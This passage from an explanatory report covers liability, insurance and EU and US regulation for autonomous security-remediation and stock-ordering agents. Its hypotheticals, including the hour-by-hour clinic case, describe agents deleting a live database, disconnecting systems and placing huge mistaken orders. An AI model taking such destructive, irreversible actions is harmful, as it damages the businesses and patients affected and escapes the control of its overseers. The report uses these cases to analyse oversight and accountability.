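Suing the vendor directly is harder. Another group of passengers sued CrowdStrike, which announced that a federal court had dismissed the case. The court held that a federal law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services, even if the defendant is a software company. That reasoning applies only to airlines, so it wouldn't protect a vendor whose agent had disconnected a bank. But if the bank's customers had lost only money, their claims might still fail because of the economic loss rule or because the vendor owed them no duty of care.

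The firm that uses the agent tends to bear the loss from the agent's errors, because customers can claim from the firm, but the firm's own claim against the vendor may be capped at a year's fees.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, but exempts free open-source software developed outside any commercial activity. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and it can be liable for a defect introduced by its own later update.

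Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, data used for professional purposes, or property that the owner uses only for work.

The retailer's surplus stock and the ticket company's lost sales wouldn't qualify, nor would the disappointment and wasted train fares of any fans who missed a concert because of the outage. A claim is more likely if an agent wrongly shut down a hospital system and a patient suffered harm, or if it deleted the only copy of a family's photographs from an online storage service. Companies must still rely on their contracts and national law for nearly everything else.

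### What insurers will cover

Insurance could cover losses that the vendor doesn't pay for, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to them. Property insurance may pay if a warehouse burns down, but not if a retailer buys 20,000 units too many, because insurers generally treat a poor purchase as a business risk that the buyer should bear.

The ticket company may do better with cyber insurance, which often covers income lost during an outage. Some policies cover only outages caused by an attack, while others also cover accidental system failures, which could include a wrong containment. Many begin to pay only after a waiting period. If the ticket company's waiting period is eight hours, it will recover nothing for the sales it lost in the four-hour outage. Wrong containments that staff reverse quickly can be expensive and still end before coverage begins.

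Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover injuries and damage to other people's property, so they never covered most ordering errors, and the exclusions wouldn't change that. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. That could matter more, because a software vendor might use professional liability insurance to pay a customer's claim.

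Whether a claim is paid could depend on how these exclusions define AI. Microsoft's attack disruption relies largely on models that don't generate text, so its errors might be covered under a policy that excludes only generative AI but not under one that excludes all AI. After an outage that involved a fixed rule, a trained model and a language-model agent, the firm and its insurer could disagree about which of the three caused the loss. A detailed log would help settle the dispute.

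Some insurers do cover AI that performs worse than promised. Munich Re, a German insurer, has sold such cover since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a similar product, developed by the start-up Armilla, in 2025. These policies need an agreed standard of performance. An insurer might test a triage agent, find that it judges 95% of alerts correctly and pay for certain losses if that falls to 85%. The firm would still bear the cost of errors in the 5% of alerts that the agent was expected to misjudge.

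A firm that has never measured its agent's error rate would find it hard to buy insurance against the agent's errors, because neither the firm nor the insurer could work out a suitable premium or tell when performance had fallen. The firm could still set aside its own money to cover losses. If it expected five wrong orders a year at $40,000 each, it would need $200,000, and more if several could happen in the same month.

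## What regulation requires of firms that use these agents

Contracts and insurance settle who pays for an agent's mistakes, but regulators can also require a firm to control its systems beforehand and report serious failures afterwards. Most security and ordering agents fall outside the strictest rules of the EU's AI Act. Older laws on cybersecurity, personal data and company accounts do more to govern them, usually without mentioning AI.

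### Whether the AI Act treats these agents as high-risk

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is that it is, or is part of, a regulated product that needs an independent safety assessment. The second is that its intended use appears in Annex III, a list that covers areas such as employment, border control and critical infrastructure.

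The infrastructure entry comes closest to cloud security. It covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, sets out three conditions that must all be met:

1. The provider intends the system to be a safety component.
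2. The system helps to manage and operate one of these kinds of infrastructure.
3. The firm using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive on resilience.

An agent could therefore be high-risk at one data centre but not at another that lacks the designation.

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, narrows the category further. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure can function without. It excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

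The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classes a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. It does not class software that manages trouble tickets or optimises a network as high-risk, or a system that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff. That last system is very close to what a triage agent does.

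The grid monitor only raises alerts and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that acts to stop attacks from spreading is harder to classify. Suppose an agent at a designated data centre could disconnect any machine it judged compromised, including the one that runs the fire alarms. Its purpose would still be cybersecurity, but the Act's definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers people or property. The cybersecurity exclusion is in a recital, which can't override the definition in an article, so a court might not accept it. A hard limit that kept the agent away from the fire controls would reduce both the danger and the legal doubt.

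Ordinary stock ordering is easier to classify, because nothing in Annex III covers buying goods. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation now don't count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The retailer that bought 20,000 surplus units lost money but endangered nobody. If the retailer also used the software to rate warehouse workers' performance, that use could fall under Annex III's employment entry.

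The examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* aren't binding. They date from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, and the Commission invited comments on the guidelines until 23 July 2026, ahead of formal adoption. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

### How marketing or a new use can change the answer

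An agent's classification depends on the purpose its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents an agent as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat its purpose as including high-risk uses, particularly feasible and foreseeable ones. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't help a provider whose sales material promotes them.

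A customer can also change an agent's classification by changing how it is used. If a data centre buys an agent to sort trouble tickets and then lets it control the fire alarms, the data centre may take on the provider's legal duties. The original vendor must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system.

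Adding human approval doesn't remove an agent from the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that under the draft guidelines, human involvement changes neither a system's purpose nor the area in which it operates. A vendor can't avoid the high-risk category by dividing the work among several agents either, because linked agents are assessed as a whole under the guidelines if their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

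### What oversight the Act would demand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

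Article 26 places duties on deployers, the firms that use high-risk AI systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* states that deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months, and inform providers and authorities of risks or incidents. They must also tell affected workers and their representatives if they use the system in a workplace.

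These rules do not require a person to approve every action. A fire alarm controller could act immediately, provided that a competent person could override and stop it. A technician who can monitor the system but needs a manager's permission to stop it would probably not have enough authority.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can warn reviewers not to trust its agent too readily, but the employer decides how long they have for each case. The employer's duty to provide "necessary support" might include giving them enough time, though Article 26 sets no minimum time or maximum workload.

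The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that replaces the model behind its agent may struggle to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly, especially if the new model makes different decisions.

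The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. Firms that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

Some parts of the Act apply even to agents that aren't high-risk. Firms must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them, although the Omnibus made clear that firms needn't guarantee any particular level. Since August 2026, providers have also had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that negotiates with a supplier's sales staff by email would normally have to identify itself as AI.

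### Laws that apply whether or not AI is involved

A firm can fall under several of the laws below at once.

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Mostly medium and large firms in listed sectors | Cyber risk management and incident reports | First warning within 24 hours |
| DORA (EU) | Most financial firms | Control of IT risks, changes and suppliers, and incident reports | First report within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of awareness |
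| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Organisations that handle personal data | Security, the ability to restore data, and breach reports | 72 hours |
| SEC incident disclosure rule (US) | Companies that file public reports in the US | Disclosure of material cyber incidents | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| Internal control rules (US) | Companies that file public reports in the US | Controls over transactions, assets and financial reports | Continuous, with an annual assessment |

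#### NIS2

NIS2 covers sectors including energy, transport, health, cloud services, data centres, online marketplaces and food wholesale. It doesn't cover an ordinary clothing shop. Most covered firms have at least 50 staff or exceed financial thresholds of €10 million. EU countries had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and several were late, so a firm has to check its own country's version.

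The directive requires covered firms to manage risks through measures such as access control, backups, supplier security and incident response plans. Their directors must approve and oversee these measures. Although the directive contains no rule about agents, a firm that gave a remediation agent one password for both its live data and its backups would struggle to defend that arrangement.

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. A mistaken containment action by an agent can therefore be an incident, and the firm must report it if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable damage to others. A 2024 EU regulation sets more exact thresholds for cloud providers, such as a complete outage of more than 30 minutes.

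#### DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses since January 2025. These firms report major IT incidents under DORA instead of NIS2.

DORA also requires financial firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their systems, including changes to security settings. A careful firm would put nearly the same sequence of checks around a remediation agent. DORA doesn't specify that a person must approve each change separately, so a bank might approve a narrow class of reversible changes in advance and let an agent carry them out. Letting an agent make any change it considers useful would be much harder to justify.

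#### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts accidental destruction and loss of data as breaches, as well as theft. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities extends this to a temporary loss of access. If a security agent locks a hospital out of its patient records for an afternoon, the hospital may have to report a breach even if nobody has copied any files.

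The organisation responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not have to report.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. The 72-hour rule applies until a change becomes law. The proposal is separate from the AI Omnibus, which does not change the GDPR's breach rules.

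#### American disclosure and control rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (important to a reasonable investor). Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The SEC's definition of an incident covers "unauthorized" events, and the SEC said when it adopted the rule in 2023 that these can include accidents. In May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the rule.

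Under this definition, a company that gave an agent permission to delete databases could argue that the agent's deletion was authorised, even though nobody wanted it. The argument seems weak, because permission to use a tool doesn't cover every mistake made with it. A company that wrote down what its agent was allowed to do would leave less room for dispute.

Agents that place orders are more likely to raise problems under internal-control rules. Since 1977, American law has required listed companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A buyer's signature on one order is specific authorisation. A policy that lets an agent buy approved products up to a monthly limit can be general authorisation, so a person doesn't have to read each order, but the company must be able to show that the limits exist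 and work.

The same law requires companies to compare recorded assets with actual ones at reasonable intervals. A physical stock count would reveal the theft of 40 units that caused the ordering software's error in an earlier example. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must report on those controls.

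These rules protect the accuracy of the accounts but don't prevent poor purchases. If the retailer can sell its surplus units only for less than it paid, it generally has to value them at the lower price and record the loss. The accounts are then correct, even though the retailer still holds the surplus.

### A deleted database, hour by hour

Suppose an EU cloud company with 200 staff runs an appointment service for 40 small clinics. At 08:50 on Monday 2 November 2026, its remediation agent deletes the live database, which takes down the whole service. At 09:30, engineers realise what has happened. They restore a backup by mid-afternoon, but the appointments made since Saturday are lost.

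The complete outage lasted more than 30 minutes, so the cloud company must report it under NIS2. The clinics decide how to use the patients' data, so they must notify the data protection authority. The cloud company only handles the data for them and must inform them without undue delay, which it does at 11:00.

| Latest time | Who reports to whom | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, without undue delay | Cloud company to the clinics | The loss of patients' data |
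| Tuesday 3 November, 09:30 | Cloud company to the national cyber authority or response team | An early warning, including whether it suspects an attack |
| Thursday 5 November, 09:30 | Cloud company to the same body | A first assessment of severity and impact |
| Thursday 5 November, 11:00 | Each clinic to its data protection authority | The breach, the people affected and the response |
| Without undue delay, if the risk is high | Each clinic to its patients | What happened and what they should do |
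| Saturday 5 December | Cloud company to the cyber authority or response team | A final report with the likely root cause |

The final report is due one month after the company sends its assessment, so the last date in the table assumes that the company sends it on 5 November. The table has no entries under the AI Act because this agent isn't high-risk.

A bank would have less time to report. If it became aware of a similar deletion at 09:30 and classed it as a major incident at 13:00, it would have to send its financial regulator a first report by 17:00 the same day. An intermediate report would be due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one within a month of the intermediate report. If the cloud company belonged to an American listed group that judged the incident material on Wednesday 4 November, the group would have to disclose it to investors by Tuesday 10 November.

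The reporting deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of the incident. If the agent had deleted the database on Friday night and nobody had looked until Monday, the 24-hour period might not have started until Monday. But the agent's log would have recorded the deletion on Friday, and neither NIS2 nor the GDPR specifies whether such an entry makes the company aware. Whatever the legal answer, a firm that leaves agents running at weekends needs an alarm that reaches a person, at least so that someone can respond before the clinics open on Monday.

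The retailer's mistaken order for 28,400 units would trigger none of these reports, because it compromised no data or service and $284,000 is unlikely to be material to a large chain. The error would appear in the quarterly accounts only as part of a larger total.

### Official guidance on agents

Since 2025, several public bodies have published guidance that deals with agents directly. None of the documents below binds private firms by itself, but a contract can make one binding, and a court or regulator might use one to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

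Singapore has gone furthest in guiding firms that use AI agents. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises firms to limit an agent's tools and data from the start, require human approval at significant points such as before irreversible actions, and check whether that approval remains effective as reviewers grow used to the agent. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had issued a draft addendum on securing agents for public comment in October 2025.

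The American standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on how to secure agents that make lasting changes outside their own systems, a description that fits both remediation and ordering agents. In February 2026, NIST announced a wider initiative on agent standards.

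Cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries published joint principles in December 2025 for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight and a way to fail safely. This guidance would be relevant to a warehouse whose agent controls machinery as well as placing orders, but it is of little help to a firm that only wants to know how much stock an agent may buy.

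The EU's Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies in its codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code helps authorities identify which assessors are competent to examine agentic systems. It creates no new duty for the firms that use them.

### Whether existing law is enough

The case for relying on existing law is that it makes firms responsible for results. Whether an engineer, a script or an agent deletes the database, the clinics' patients lose the same appointments and the same reports are due. A law written around today's agents could also go out of date quickly, or encourage vendors to describe their products as something else. According to the Omnibus, the AI Act imposed a heavier burden than its drafters had expected, largely because the standards and authorities needed to apply it weren't ready. Adding rules for agents now could repeat that problem.

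A firm could also breach existing law before its agent causes any harm. A bank could breach DORA by letting an agent alter its security settings without testing or approval, and a listed retailer could breach the American rules on internal controls by giving an agent unlimited power to spend.

The opposing case starts from the AI Act's criteria for oversight, which are mainly physical danger and certain effects on people's lives and rights. Under these criteria, Article 14 does not require human oversight of a security agent that can lock every employee out of a company, but it may require it for a fire alarm controller in the same building. The exclusion for cybersecurity has a sensible purpose, since firms might delay installing protection if it brought heavy paperwork. But it treats software that acts alone the same as software that warns a person, and that difference matters most here.

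Reporting rules also depend on somebody noticing serious harm. An agent that wrongly closes an alert leaves nothing to report until someone discovers the attack, and one that buys five extra units of each of 10,000 products may never cross a reporting threshold. Even when firms report incidents, the authorities may not learn how often agents are at fault. A final report under NIS2 must give the likely root cause, but a firm could truthfully write "misconfigured role", as Amazon did in its public account of the Cost Explorer interruption.

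The case for new rules is therefore stronger for records and limits than for approval. If firms had to approve every action, staff would rush the approvals, which would then offer little protection. Rules could instead require firms to log each action, state in the incident report whether software chose it, and enforce a limit outside the model. These requirements would cost less and apply equally to an old script and a new agent. DORA already requires banks to do much of this for changes to their systems. A retailer whose agent spends millions on inventory has no equivalent duty unless the retailer is publicly listed, and even then the rules concern its financial accounts.
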